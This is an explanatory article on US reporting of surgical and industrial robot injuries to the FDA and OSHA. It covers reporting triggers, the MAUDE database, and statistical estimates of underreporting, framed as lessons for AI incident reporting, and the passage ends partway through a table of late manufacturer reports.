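# Surgical and Industrial Robot Injury Reports: What They Miss and What They Teach AI Incident Reporting

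## How robot injuries are supposed to be reported

Robots injure patients in operating rooms and workers in factories and warehouses. In the United States, hospitals, manufacturers and employers must report many of these injuries. Reports about surgical robots go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Reports about industrial robots go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law. Neither agency designed its system for robots. The FDA uses the same system for pacemakers and insulin pumps, and OSHA uses the same one for ladders and forklifts.

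These records matter outside medicine and manufacturing because governments have begun to require similar reports from AI companies. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* hold device reports from as early as 1984, and OSHA's present rule on severe injuries took effect in January 2015. Years ago, both agencies settled the questions that drafters of AI laws now face: which events require a report (the *reporting trigger*), who must file it, how quickly, and how much of it the public may read.

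### The machines

Most research on surgical robot injuries concerns one product, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. The surgeon controls it from a console a few steps from the patient, using a pair of hand controls and a magnified three-dimensional view. According to an FDA recall notice, its four arms hold up to three instruments and a camera, and move inside the patient as the surgeon's hands move. Motors, cables, electrical current and software link the controls to the instruments, and any of them can fail. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 14 years of FDA reports and found burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into patients, current arcing from instruments, unintended instrument movements, and video failures.

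Surgical robots are widely used, and their use is growing. Intuitive reported more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, an industry guide. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. That article reports on an FDA meeting, opened on 2 December 2026, about robots that act with some autonomy or that a surgeon controls from a distance.

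The traditional industrial robot is an arm that welds, lifts or paints inside a fenced cell. Workers come within its reach mainly when they go in to clear a jam, make a repair or program a new movement. Mobile robots carry goods across a warehouse floor, and collaborative robots work next to people without a fence. *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview by the federal research agency NIOSH (the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health), lists the main dangers as being struck, crushed, or caught between the machine and something solid. NIOSH counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017.

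### From the operating room to the FDA

Suppose a surgeon is removing a patient's uterus with a da Vinci robot when current arcs from a damaged instrument and burns the bowel. The surgeon sees and repairs the burn, and the patient spends an extra week in hospital. This is an *adverse event*, which is an injury, death or device malfunction connected with the use of a medical device, whatever its cause.

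The duty to report falls first on the hospital. The federal rule on medical device reporting, *21 CFR Part 803*, classes hospitals as "device user facilities", along with nursing homes and outpatient surgery centres. Physicians' offices are excluded, as the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explains. Under Part 803, a hospital becomes aware of an event when medical personnel who are employed by it or formally affiliated with it learn of the event. The surgeon's own knowledge therefore starts the hospital's 10-work-day reporting period, even if the surgeon is not on the payroll.

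The hospital sends its report to Intuitive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?* requires hospitals to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but a serious injury only to the manufacturer, unless the hospital does not know who that is. The hospital therefore does not have to tell the FDA about the burn until it files its annual summary. An injury is legally "serious" if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. The burn meets that standard because the bowel had to be repaired.

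Intuitive now has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. It may already have been aware of the event, because a manufacturer counts as aware as soon as any of its employees is, including a visiting technician or sales representative. Part 803 also requires the manufacturer to investigate the event and send a follow-up report when it learns more.

| Who reports | Event | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
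| Hospital or other user facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 work days |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for urgent action to protect public health, or a type of event on which the FDA has requested fast reports | FDA | 5 work days |
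| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |

Reporting is voluntary for everyone else. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page encourages patients, nurses and surgeons acting on their own account to use MedWatch, the agency's voluntary reporting programme. Hospitals can also use MedWatch for malfunctions that hurt nobody, which the law does not require them to report. Distributors must keep files of incidents, according to the FDA's *eMDR* page, but do not have to submit them.

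In most cases, a report is due once there is reasonable ground to think that a device "may have caused or contributed to" a patient's death or serious injury. This threshold is deliberately low. Observations and opinions can be enough under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally Applicable Requirements for Individual Adverse Event Reports*, and nobody has to establish a defect. Part 803's definition of the phrase includes user error, so a surgeon's mistake with a robot that works properly is reportable if it does serious harm.

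No report is due if someone qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that the device played no part. Under Part 803, those qualified include physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers. A visible arc and a visible burn leave little room for that conclusion. But if nobody sees the arc and the patient comes back ten days later with an abscess, the hospital must decide whether to suspect an unnoticed burn or an ordinary complication of the operation. If it reasonably decides on the ordinary complication, it may lawfully send no report. *Attribution*, the judgement that a harm came from the machine, its user, the organisation or an existing risk, therefore starts before any report exists.

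A manufacturer must also report a malfunction that injured no one, such as an instrument arcing without the current touching tissue, if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The rule therefore covers some *near misses*, failures that could have caused harm but did not.

### What MAUDE holds

The FDA publishes the reports in its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. Anyone can search the last ten years of reports and download older ones. The agency adds new reports monthly. If the hospital and Intuitive each use all the time the law gives them, the report of the bowel burn reaches the FDA about six weeks after the operation and can take another month to appear in public.

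A typical entry in the FDA's device report files contains the device's brand and manufacturer, the date, a classification as death, injury or malfunction, codes for what went wrong with the device and the patient, and a written description. The manufacturer can add its own account and state whether it examined the device. The FDA deletes anything that identifies the patient, the hospital or the person who reported the event. It also keeps a separate record for each source, so if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same burn, there will be four records of it. The FDA receives more than two million reports each year across all kinds of devices.

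Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the 10,624 surgical robot reports from 2000 to 2013 that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected. The rest were voluntary. In 40 cases, the manufacturer had learned of the event from a published article or a legal dispute.

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. It also warns that the reports cannot be used to calculate a rate of injury, partly because they lack a *denominator*, the amount of use (such as procedures or hours of robot operation) by which a count is divided. The FDA can grant exemptions from individual reporting. Some of these permit *summary reporting*, in which a company files many events together in one report or spreadsheet. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products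 harm* (Kenner, 2026) described research showing that this practice continues.

The FDA plans to replace MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. It launched AEMS on 11 March 2026 and said that device reports would move there and MAUDE would close in May, but that timetable seems to have slipped. In late July users could still search MAUDE, and the FDA's data page still listed the move as upcoming. *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of notices from the FDA's device centre, includes no announcement of the move between 3 August and 25 November, though this is only weak evidence of whether it has happened.

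The date matters little to anyone with a duty to report. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's analysis, AEMS leaves the reporting requirements unchanged, apart from some changes to the codes that companies enter. It should make reports easier to access by putting device reports back to 1986 in one place, with tools for sorting and charting them. The FDA's new draft guidance on surgical robots, which Kelly (2026) covered in September in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, deals with applications to market a device, not injury reports.

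### From the factory floor to OSHA

Suppose a worker steps into a robot cell to free a stuck part, and the arm moves and pins her hand against a fixture. Her employer's reporting duties depend almost entirely on what happens to her body in the next day.

If an injured worker dies, the employer must tell OSHA within 8 hours. The employer has 24 hours to report an inpatient hospitalisation, an amputation or the loss of an eye. A report of any of these three is a *severe injury report*. OSHA handles deaths separately and leaves them out of its severe injury data. Under 29 CFR 1904.39, both deadlines run from when the employer learns of the outcome. The employer can report by phone or through an online form.

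Unlike the FDA's test, the test for employers depends only on whether the injury is work-related and severe enough. An employer need not consider whether the robot malfunctioned, whether the worker bypassed a safety gate or whether the fence was in the wrong place. This removes most of the argument about causes from the decision to report, but it also allows an employer to comply fully while writing very little about the machine.

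A good deal of harm falls below the threshold:

- An emergency department sets a broken wrist and sends the worker home.
- A surgeon pins crushed fingers at an outpatient clinic.
- A hospital keeps a worker with concussion overnight, but only for observation.
- The worker goes home, gets worse, and enters hospital two days later. The admission must come within 24 hours of the accident to count.
- The robot strips the skin from a hand. OSHA's definition of amputation excludes this, although it includes a lost fingertip, even one that a surgeon sews back on.

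The rule does not cover near misses. If the arm sweeps through the spot where the worker stood a second earlier, the employer does not have to report it to OSHA. Many of the injuries in the list belong in the log that most employers with more than ten workers must keep, but a log entry is not a severe injury report and does not require the employer to contact OSHA.

After a severe injury report, OSHA either inspects the site or asks the employer to investigate and write back with proposed remedies. OSHA publishes the case about six months later. Employers filed 9,034 such reports in 2024, according to OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses*. They covered 7,327 hospitalisations and 2,426 amputations, and some involved both. More than half of the amputations, 1,348, were in manufacturing. These totals include all kinds of accidents, and OSHA can't easily pick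 out robot cases because the coding scheme it uses for injuries for years had no code for robots.

OSHA's public entries give the employer's name and address and a short narrative, but they have no field for the machine's maker. The FDA's public entries in MAUDE name the maker, but the agency deletes the hospital's name. As a result, OSHA's entries lack the field needed to check whether one model of robot arm keeps hurting people, and MAUDE's lack the one needed to check whether one hospital keeps having trouble with its da Vinci.

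An injury can fall under both systems. If a da Vinci arm crushes a nurse's hand, OSHA's rule applies because the hospital is her employer, and Part 803 applies because it treats staff injured by a device at work as patients of the facility.

### The states that federal data leave out

Federal OSHA covers only about half of American workers. A state may run its own safety agency under a plan that OSHA approves, and employers covered by the plan report to the state. Twenty-two states and territories have plans that cover private companies: Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, North Carolina, Oregon, Puerto Rico, South Carolina, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont, Virginia, Washington and Wyoming. Seven more (Connecticut, Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and the US Virgin Islands) have plans that cover only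 state and local government workers, so a private factory in Illinois still reports to federal OSHA.

OSHA's severe injury data exclude employers under these plans but include federally covered workplaces in the same states, such as post offices. This omission matters for robot injuries because Michigan, Indiana, Kentucky, Tennessee and South Carolina all have large car industries, and car plants are among the heaviest users of robot arms. If a worker loses a finger to a welding robot at a plant in Ohio, the injury appears in the federal data, but the same injury at a plant in Michigan does not.

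### Other records of the same injury

An injury that one of these systems misses may still be recorded elsewhere. The fullest source for deaths at work is the *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles each year for the whole country, including the states with their own plans. Bureau staff match death certificates, workers' compensation files, police and agency reports, and news stories until they have several documents for a death, so they do not rely on the employer alone.

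For injuries that workers survive, the nearest equivalent is the *workers' compensation claim*, made on the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages after an injury at work. The worker does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and a broken wrist that is never reported to OSHA can still produce a claim because it needs treatment. But the files are scattered across separate state systems, and insurers hold much of the detail.

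NIOSH investigates far fewer cases, but in more depth. Its Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation programme sends investigators to selected deaths, and they report how the accident happened and how similar ones could be prevented. They issue no fines, and the reports do not name the employer. It is unclear how much of this work NIOSH can do now. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff, then later withdrew many of them. NIOSH's overview presents its Center for Occupational Robotics Research as active and directs readers to the fatality reports, but its newest figures are from 2022, so it is a poor guide to how many investigators the institute has now.

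Court files are the least systematic source but sometimes the most detailed. An injured patient can sue the hospital, the surgeon or the manufacturer. An injured worker usually cannot sue the employer, because workers' compensation replaces such suits, so the worker tends to sue the company that built or installed the robot. Lawyers on both sides collect maintenance logs, engineering documents and sworn testimony that no regulator requires on its forms. This evidence is collected only if someone sues, and a settlement can end the case before much of it becomes public.

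Researchers use these sources to check the official ones. *Underreporting* is the shortfall between the events that people should have reported and those that they did report. The *reporting fraction* expresses it as a proportion:

reporting fraction = reported events ÷ all events that met the reporting rule

As a hypothetical example, if robots cut off part of a finger for 50 workers under federal OSHA in one year and employers reported 30 of the cases, the reporting fraction would be 0.6. A hundred broken wrists treated in emergency departments would also be missing from the data, but they wouldn't change the fraction because the rule doesn't cover them. OSHA has the number of reported cases in its own files, but the number that should have been reported has to come from hospital records, insurance claims or court dockets.

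## Injuries that never reach the regulator, and how they are counted

Researchers can't count missing reports directly, so they estimate the share of injuries that reach the regulator. They match the regulator's database against another source, compare rates, or use capture-recapture. The choice of method can affect the estimate. For one set of amputations in Michigan, two reasonable calculations from the same data give reporting fractions of 42% and 31%.

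### Three ways to estimate the reporting fraction

Matching is the simplest method. A researcher takes a list of injuries from a source other than the regulator, such as hospital records, and looks for each one in the regulator's files. If the hospital records contain 100 reportable injuries and the regulator's files contain 40 of them, the estimated reporting fraction is 0.4.

The outside list should contain only events that the rule covers. A discussion under *Work-Related Amputations*, a blog post from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives an example. Researchers had found 616 amputations in medical and compensation records, while the government's survey of employers had 250. A reader correctly objected that the survey leaves out the self-employed, so part of the gap was a difference in coverage. The researchers replied that only 39 of their 616 cases were self-employed.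 Without those 39, the survey still had only 43% of the cases, so the difference in coverage explained little of the gap.

Researchers can estimate underreporting by comparing rates, which requires no names or dates. If hospitals that log every equipment failure find three per 100 operations, and the national database has 0.5 per 100, the database seems to hold about a sixth of them. This method suits MAUDE, whose public entries lack the details needed to identify a case. But it works only if the hospitals are typical and count the same kinds of event as the regulator does.

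Capture-recapture comes from wildlife biology. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a new catch carry the mark. For injuries, the two catches are two lists:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 is the number of cases on the regulator's list, n2 the number on the other list, m the number on both, and N the estimated total, including cases on neither list. The formula assumes that appearing on one list does not change a case's chance of appearing on the other. If so, the regulator should have the same share of the other list's cases (m / n2) as it has of all cases (n1 / N), which rearranges to the formula. The reporting fraction is therefore m / n2, as in matching. Capture-recapture adds an estimate of how many cases both lists missed.

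Suppose robots injure 200 workers in a state badly enough to require a report, but nobody knows that total. Employers report 80 of the injuries, hospital records contain 100, and 40 are on both lists. The formula gives the correct total, 80 × 100 / 40 = 200. The two lists together contain 140 different injuries, so 60 are on neither. The reporting fraction is 80 / 200, or 0.4.

Suppose half the injuries happen at large plants and half at small workshops. Large plants have safety staff who file reports, and the plants send injured workers to hospitals that record the injury as work-related. Small workshops tend not to file reports or send workers to such hospitals.

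| | True injuries | Employer reports | Hospital records | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plants | 100 | 70 | 80 | 56 | 100 |
| Small workshops | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 100 |
| Both together | 200 | 80 | 100 | 58 | 138 |

The lists are as long as before, but they overlap more because both cover injuries at large plants well. A researcher who pools the data estimates 138 injuries instead of 200, and a reporting fraction of 0.58 instead of 0.4. This error makes the regulator's data look more complete than it is. Calculating each row separately fixes it, but only if the researcher knows which difference between workplaces to look for. Small overlaps also make the estimates unstable. If one workshop injury were on both lists instead of two, the workshop estimate would double to 200.

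The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the lists are independent and share 40 cases, as in the first example, but a hospital codes some of the amputations as crushing injuries, so the researcher recognises only 30 of the pairs. The estimate then rises from 200 to 267, and reporting looks worse than it is.

### Surgical injuries in press and court files

In 2013 Cooper, Makary and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared the FDA's records on robotic surgery from January 2000 to August 2012 with outside sources. They looked for injuries in LexisNexis, an archive of news and legal material, and PACER, the electronic records of the federal courts. The FDA had 245 reports of complications, covering 71 deaths and 174 nonfatal injuries. Surgeons had performed more than a million robotic operations in that time.

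Eight robotic surgery cases found in the press and the courts were reported to the FDA late or not at all. According to HospiMedica's *Robotic Surgery Complications Extensively Underreported* (2013), researchers found no report for five of them after an average of 4.1 years, and the other three were reported an average of almost two years after the event. Urology Times' *Robotic surgery complications may be under-reported* (2013) adds that two of the three late reports arrived only after a news story about the case.

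Some injuries do go unreported, but eight cases can't show how many. Dividing five by 245 wouldn't give the rate, because the 245 are reports the FDA already had, not cases the researchers checked. To calculate the fraction reported, we would need to know how many reportable injuries appeared in the press and court files, and how many of those had been reported to the FDA. Eight failures would be a scandal if there were only ten such injuries, but a good result for a system of this kind if there were several hundred.

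Injuries that end up in a newspaper or a federal court are not typical either. Most malpractice suits go to state courts, which PACER does not cover. When a patient sues Intuitive, the company learns of the injury and its reporting period starts, so these injuries should be better reported than most. But patients may be more likely to sue when a hospital has handled an injury badly, and such a hospital may also have neglected its reports. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

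The researchers also had to match cases to reports by date and description, because they didn't have the names of patients or hospitals. A report with a wrong date or a vague description could therefore be in the database and still look missing. KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* describes a patient who was injured and died in 2009. The researchers found no report of his case from that year, but they found a matching one from 2010, which the FDA had received two weeks after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about him.

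Makary's wider argument was that 245 complications were implausibly few for a complex technology that surgeons had used more than a million times. The researchers also cited an anonymous survey in which nearly 57% of surgeons said they had at some point abandoned the robot for another technique after a malfunction. A surgeon who had done this once in 500 operations would count the same as one who had done it many times, so the survey shows that many surgeons have had such a failure, but not how often these failures happen.

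Even the count of 245 depends on who searches the reports. In a study published three years later, Alemzadeh and colleagues found 86 deaths and 410 injuries in reports made before 2013. Their study covered five more months, but that seems unlikely to explain a total twice as large. The two teams probably used different search terms or different rules about what to include.

Intuitive objected that the study gave a misleading impression of systematic failure. According to KFF Health News, the company said it could report events only after it became aware of them. It agreed that the country needed a more robust and standardised reporting system, and asked the researchers to repeat the study for open and laparoscopic (conventional keyhole) surgery. Claims Journal (2013) quoted Intuitive spokeswoman Angela Wonson as saying that the company often did not know what had happened until a patient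 made a legal claim. In most of the cases reported late, she wrote, the patient, surgeon and hospital had not complained in the weeks after the operation.

This is a good defence of the company, since its legal duty to report begins when it learns of an injury, but the database can be incomplete even when the company complies fully. If 100 patients suffer reportable injuries, hospitals tell Intuitive about 40, and Intuitive reports all 40, the company has met its duty and the FDA has records of only 40% of the injuries. Intuitive's request for a comparison with other surgery was also reasonable, because this study doesn't show that surgeons report robot injuries less reliably than other injuries. But even if laparoscopic injuries were also poorly reported, the robot data would still be incomplete.

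William Maisel, an FDA official, told Claims Journal that people could still draw conclusions from underreported data. That is true of some conclusions. A handful of reports can establish that an instrument sometimes arcs and burns tissue, but working out how often this happens requires knowing how many reports are missing.

### Surgical reports and hospital failure rates

Alemzadeh and colleagues compared rates instead of cases. They wrote a program that searched the device and manufacturer names in more than 2.9 million MAUDE records, removed duplicates, and extracted details from the written descriptions. They then reviewed the results by hand. Of the final 10,624 reports, reporters had labelled 144 as deaths, 1,391 as injuries and 8,061 as malfunctions. The other 1,028 had a different label or none.

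Alemzadeh and colleagues took the number of operations from Intuitive's own figures, which came to about 1,745,000 in the United States. For 2004 to 2009, they had to measure the bars in graphs from the company's investor presentations. Where two sources disagreed, they chose the larger number to keep the resulting rates low, and they describe the rates as lower bounds. They then compared them with those in published hospital studies.

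| | Rate per operation in MAUDE | Rate in published studies | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions | 0.46% | 3% (average) | About 15% |
| Injuries and deaths | 0.08% | 2% (lowest published complication rate) | About 4% |

The last column does not show that 85% of malfunctions and 96% of injuries went unreported.

The 3% figure is less reliable than it looks because it is roughly the plain average of the twelve failure rates, ranging from 0.4% to 8%, in the table of hospital studies compiled by Alemzadeh and colleagues. In that average, a study of 137 cancer operations at the University of South Alabama, with 11 failures, counts as much as a study of 8,240 prostate operations at 11 institutions, with 34. Combining the twelve studies gives 171 failures in 13,467 operations, or 1.3%. Against that rate, the MAUDE figure would be about 36% instead of 15%.

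The pooled rate isn't clearly better, though, because the studies defined failure differently. The study of 8,240 operations counted only critical failures, those that made the team reschedule the operation or finish it without the robot. A Korean team that found 43 failures in 1,797 operations included worn shafts and broken wires on individual instruments. The gap between the hospital rate and MAUDE's is large under the broadest definitions but disappears under the narrow one, which gives a hospital rate of 0.4%.

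Many of these failures were probably never reportable, because they hurt nobody and would be unlikely to cause serious harm if they recurred. If a camera cable fails before the first incision and a nurse replaces it, a hospital's reliability study should count the failure, but it may not need to be reported to MAUDE. Intuitive also changed its reporting practice in 2012, mostly for broken instrument cables, so the same kind of failure could be missing from the database one year and appear the next.

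The comparison for injuries and deaths has a more basic flaw, because published complication rates include infections, blood clots and bleeding that would have happened whatever tools the surgeon used. Nobody has to report those to the FDA, so the true reporting fraction depends on how many complications the robot or its use may have contributed to.

Nobody has a good figure for the share of complications to which the device may have contributed, so the data can't show whether most reportable events are reported or only a few. For a hypothetical 100,000 operations with 2,000 complications, the unrounded MAUDE rate gives 88 reported injuries and deaths. If the device may have contributed to 5% of the complications, 100 events were reportable, and the reporting fraction is 0.88. If it may have contributed to half of them, 1,000 were reportable, and the fraction is 0.088.

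Alemzadeh and colleagues took the gaps as confirmation that the rates were uncertain, but did not call them reporting fractions. They noted that the injury rate in MAUDE roughly matched one published prediction for robotic surgery. In their own analysis, they assumed that few injuries and deaths go unreported, because the law requires manufacturers to report them and the FDA checks. Cooper and colleagues' finding that the FDA had no report of five cases casts some doubt on that assumption, as does Intuitive's statement that it often hears of injuries only through lawyers.

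They also assumed that reporting is equally complete in every surgical specialty, and their comparison of death rates depends on this. For 2007 to 2013 they found 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, about nine times the 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. If hospitals reported deaths after heart surgery three times as completely as deaths after hysterectomies, the real difference would be about threefold. Reporting would have to differ about ninefold to remove the gap, so the first group probably does have the higher death rate, though the size of the difference may be wrong.

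The paper's confidence intervals cover only chance variation in the number of reports received, not underreporting. The interval for malfunctions, 0.45% to 0.47%, would be just as narrow if five out of six malfunctions had gone unreported.

Alemzadeh and colleagues offered their rates only as a minimum, but later papers don't always say so. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) still describes their 2000–2013 study as the most comprehensive data available, and gives 0.0834% as the overall adverse event rate of robotic surgery. That number is the average rate of injuries and deaths reported to the FDA.

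A proper match would need a second list of surgical injuries, such as the safety events that Pennsylvania hospitals report to a state body, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority. *Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, an article on training and credentialing, counts 722 such reports about robotic operations since 2005. Of these, 177 involved harm to a patient, including 10 deaths. Searching MAUDE for those of the 177 that the federal rule covers would give a direct estimate of underreporting in one state. Many may not qualify, because most were complications of a procedure, treatment or test. The missing hospital names would also slow the search.

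A search of insurance claims would also miss some robot injuries, because the procedure codes do not identify every robotic operation. *Claims-Based Studies Underestimate Adoption of Robotic Surgery* (DuCoin, 2026) summarises research on nearly three million procedures by Wall-Wieler and colleagues, who compared the codes on claims with operative and registry data and found that the codes missed robotic operations.

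### Amputations and other severe injuries at work

Workplace injuries are easier to match between sources because employers, hospitals and insurers all record names and dates. The figures that follow cover workplace injuries from every cause, so none of them is the fraction of robot injuries that are reported.

The best-known estimate is that employers fail to report "perhaps 50 percent or more" of severe injuries. David Michaels, who headed OSHA when the present rule took effect, made it in a March 2016 evaluation of the rule's first year. *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program*, a 2018 audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, lists what he relied on. State workers' compensation programmes had supplied claims for injuries that employers had not reported. Employers also thought they risked little by not reporting, and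 many small and medium-sized firms had not heard of the rule. These last two points explain why employers might not report, but only the compensation claims measure underreporting, and OSHA had claims data from only some states.

The auditors found little evidence to strengthen the estimate. They surveyed 26 states and territories that run their own safety agencies, and nine replied. Three used compensation data to look for unreported injuries. One estimated that less than 25% of injuries went unreported, another estimated about half, and the third gave no figure. Yet the audit's summary omits the word "perhaps" and presents the 50% figure as something that estimates show.

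According to the audit, OSHA may not know about severe injuries at an estimated 23,000 employers. Employers had reported 23,282 severe injuries by April 2017. If half of all severe injuries go unreported, the number unreported equals the number reported, so the 23,000 figure seems to be derived from Michaels's estimate and isn't new evidence for it.

Better evidence came from Massachusetts, where private employers report to federal OSHA. Grattan, Davis and colleagues studied employers' compliance with the amputation reporting rule there and presented updated findings in 2017. The Inspector General's audit attributes the analysis to the state's Department of Public Health. The researchers checked amputations in workers' compensation data against employers' reports to OSHA and found that employers had reported fewer than half. Of the most serious cases, employers had reported 38 of 120, or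 32%.

The match included only serious cases, so the unreported injuries were not just ones so slight that employers doubted whether the rule applied. But the result comes from only 120 cases in one state, in the early years of the rule. With so few cases, chance alone could move the figure by about eight percentage points in either direction.

OSHA also requires a yearly injury summary from each workplace with at least 250 employees that has to keep injury records, and from those with 20 to 249 employees in certain industries, including manufacturing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later used census data on workplace size and industry to estimate how many summaries OSHA should have received. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) found that more than half were missing in each year it studied.

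| Year | Share that filed | Workplaces that filed | Workplaces that should have filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 35% | 159,000 | 451,000 |
| 2017 | 42% | 189,000 | 454,000 |
| 2018 | 46% | 212,000 | 459,000 |

GAO cautioned that these estimates cannot establish whether employers broke the law, partly because the census categories do not quite match the rule. It also excluded roughly 90,000 of the 763,000 summaries for technical reasons, such as a missing industry code. Even if all of these came from workplaces that had to file, employers would have submitted fewer than half of the required summaries over the three years.

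The 35% to 46% is a share of workplaces, not of injuries. A workplace with no injuries must still file, so a missing summary could represent any number of injuries, including none. This was the only check here that needed no injury records. GAO could do it because someone outside OSHA keeps a count of workplaces. The same check wouldn't work for the severe injury rule, because an employer with nothing to report sends nothing, and OSHA can't distinguish that employer from one hiding an amputation.

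The most thorough and most recent match is in *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2024), which studied amputations in Michigan from 2016 to 2018. Michigan runs its own safety agency but has the same 24-hour rule. It also requires all 134 of its hospitals to report work-related injuries to a separate surveillance system. The researchers reviewed the medical records and excluded self-employed workers, industries outside OSHA's authority, and hospital visits more than 24 hours after the amputation. They then matched the hospital cases to employers' reports to the agency by worker, employer, date and type of amputation.

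Employers reported 575 amputations and hospitals reported 1,153. Only 362 appeared on both lists; 791 appeared only on the hospitals' list and 213 only on the employers'. Reilly and colleagues divided the employers' 575 by the 1,366 distinct cases to get a compliance rate of 42.1%. Compliance did not improve significantly over the three years, despite the state's efforts to publicise the rule.

That calculation leaves out amputations that appear on neither list. Using capture-recapture, the researchers estimated that there were another 465 (95% confidence interval 370 to 561). Their model was more elaborate than the basic formula, but the formula gives the same answer: 575 × 1,153 / 362 is about 1,831, or 465 more than 1,366. With that total, employers reported 31% of amputations, not 42%. The 31% is also the figure to compare with the 32% from Massachusetts, since both are the share of an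 outside list that the regulator had received, though the two states used different outside lists.

The Michigan lists may not have been fully independent, but differences in employer size had little effect on the estimate. The problem in the invented example could easily have arisen, since employers with 250 or more workers reported 68% of the known amputations and employers with ten or fewer reported 18%. However, the hospital system was better at finding cases from small employers than from large ones. For the cases where employer size is known, applying the formula separately to small, medium and large employers gives about 1,600 amputations, while pooling them gives about 1,655. If anything, then, employer size makes the pooled estimate slightly too high. The lists could still be linked in other ways. For example, a worker who is afraid to say how the injury happened may be missing from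 both.

Some of the unreported amputations may not have been reportable. State inspectors visited 76 of the employers whose cases only hospitals had reported, and cited 45 of them for failing to report. In some of the other cases, the employer said that the injury had first looked like a crushed finger or an open fracture, or the amputation had taken place more than 24 hours after the accident. In the 213 cases that hospitals missed, a clinic may have treated the worker, or a hospital may have coded the injury as a laceration. Failing to match an employer's report with a hospital's record of the same injury would make employers' reporting look worse than it was.

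Employers may also underreport injuries other than amputations. In an earlier study, the same group found that Michigan employers had failed to report 56% of the work-related hospital admissions that the rule covers.

The Michigan data also suggest that workers' compensation claims are a poor measure of how many injuries occur. Only 53% of the 1,366 amputations appeared among the state's paid claims, although the claims file is supposed to include amputations regardless of how much work the person missed. Reilly and colleagues also cite Illinois research that found 3,984 amputations between 2000 and 2007 in hospital discharge data, a trauma registry and compensation claims. Only 653 appeared in more than one source, and eight appeared in all three. Claims are still useful for finding individual cases that employers did not report, but checking against claims alone misses every injury that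 produced no claim. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Compliance inspections of severe amputations* (2023) describes using claims to supplement employers' reports and choose workplaces to inspect.

When employers did not report amputations, other workers stayed in danger for longer. Inspectors typically arrived 25 days after the injury if the employer had reported it, and 125 days after if only a hospital had. The hazard that caused the amputation was still there in 50% of inspections where the employer had reported and 70% where only a hospital had. At one factory, a press cut off a worker's finger when a colleague started it. The employer did not report the injury, and the press was still unsafe when an inspector came 62 days later.

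The Michigan results suggest that robot injuries may be better reported than average. Robot arms are most common in manufacturing and at large companies, and both reported a larger share of their amputations than other employers did. Manufacturers reported 60% of their known cases, and 76% of those in which a running machine had caught the worker. Among hospital cases alone, manufacturers had reported 48%. The rate for robot amputations could be higher or lower than these figures, because the study sorted injuries into sixteen causes, including saws, presses, forklifts and animal bites, but had no category for robots.

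## Reports that are late, misfiled or filed in bulk

The reporting fraction counts an injury as reported once the regulator has any record of it, but that record can still be nearly useless to a surgeon who wants to know whether an instrument is safe. If the report arrives three years late, the instrument may have burned other patients in the meantime. If the manufacturer has labelled it "Malfunction", a search for injuries will not find it. If it covers a thousand injuries, counting reports will greatly understate the number of injuries.

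### Late reports

In March 2025, *The BMJ* published a study of how often medical device manufacturers meet the 30-day deadline for reporting an event. Alexander Everhart of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues examined every initial manufacturer report that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, a total of 4.4 million reports from 3,028 manufacturers. For each report, they counted the days from when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event to when the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives the results.

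| Time between the manufacturer learning of the event and the FDA receiving the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the dates are missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

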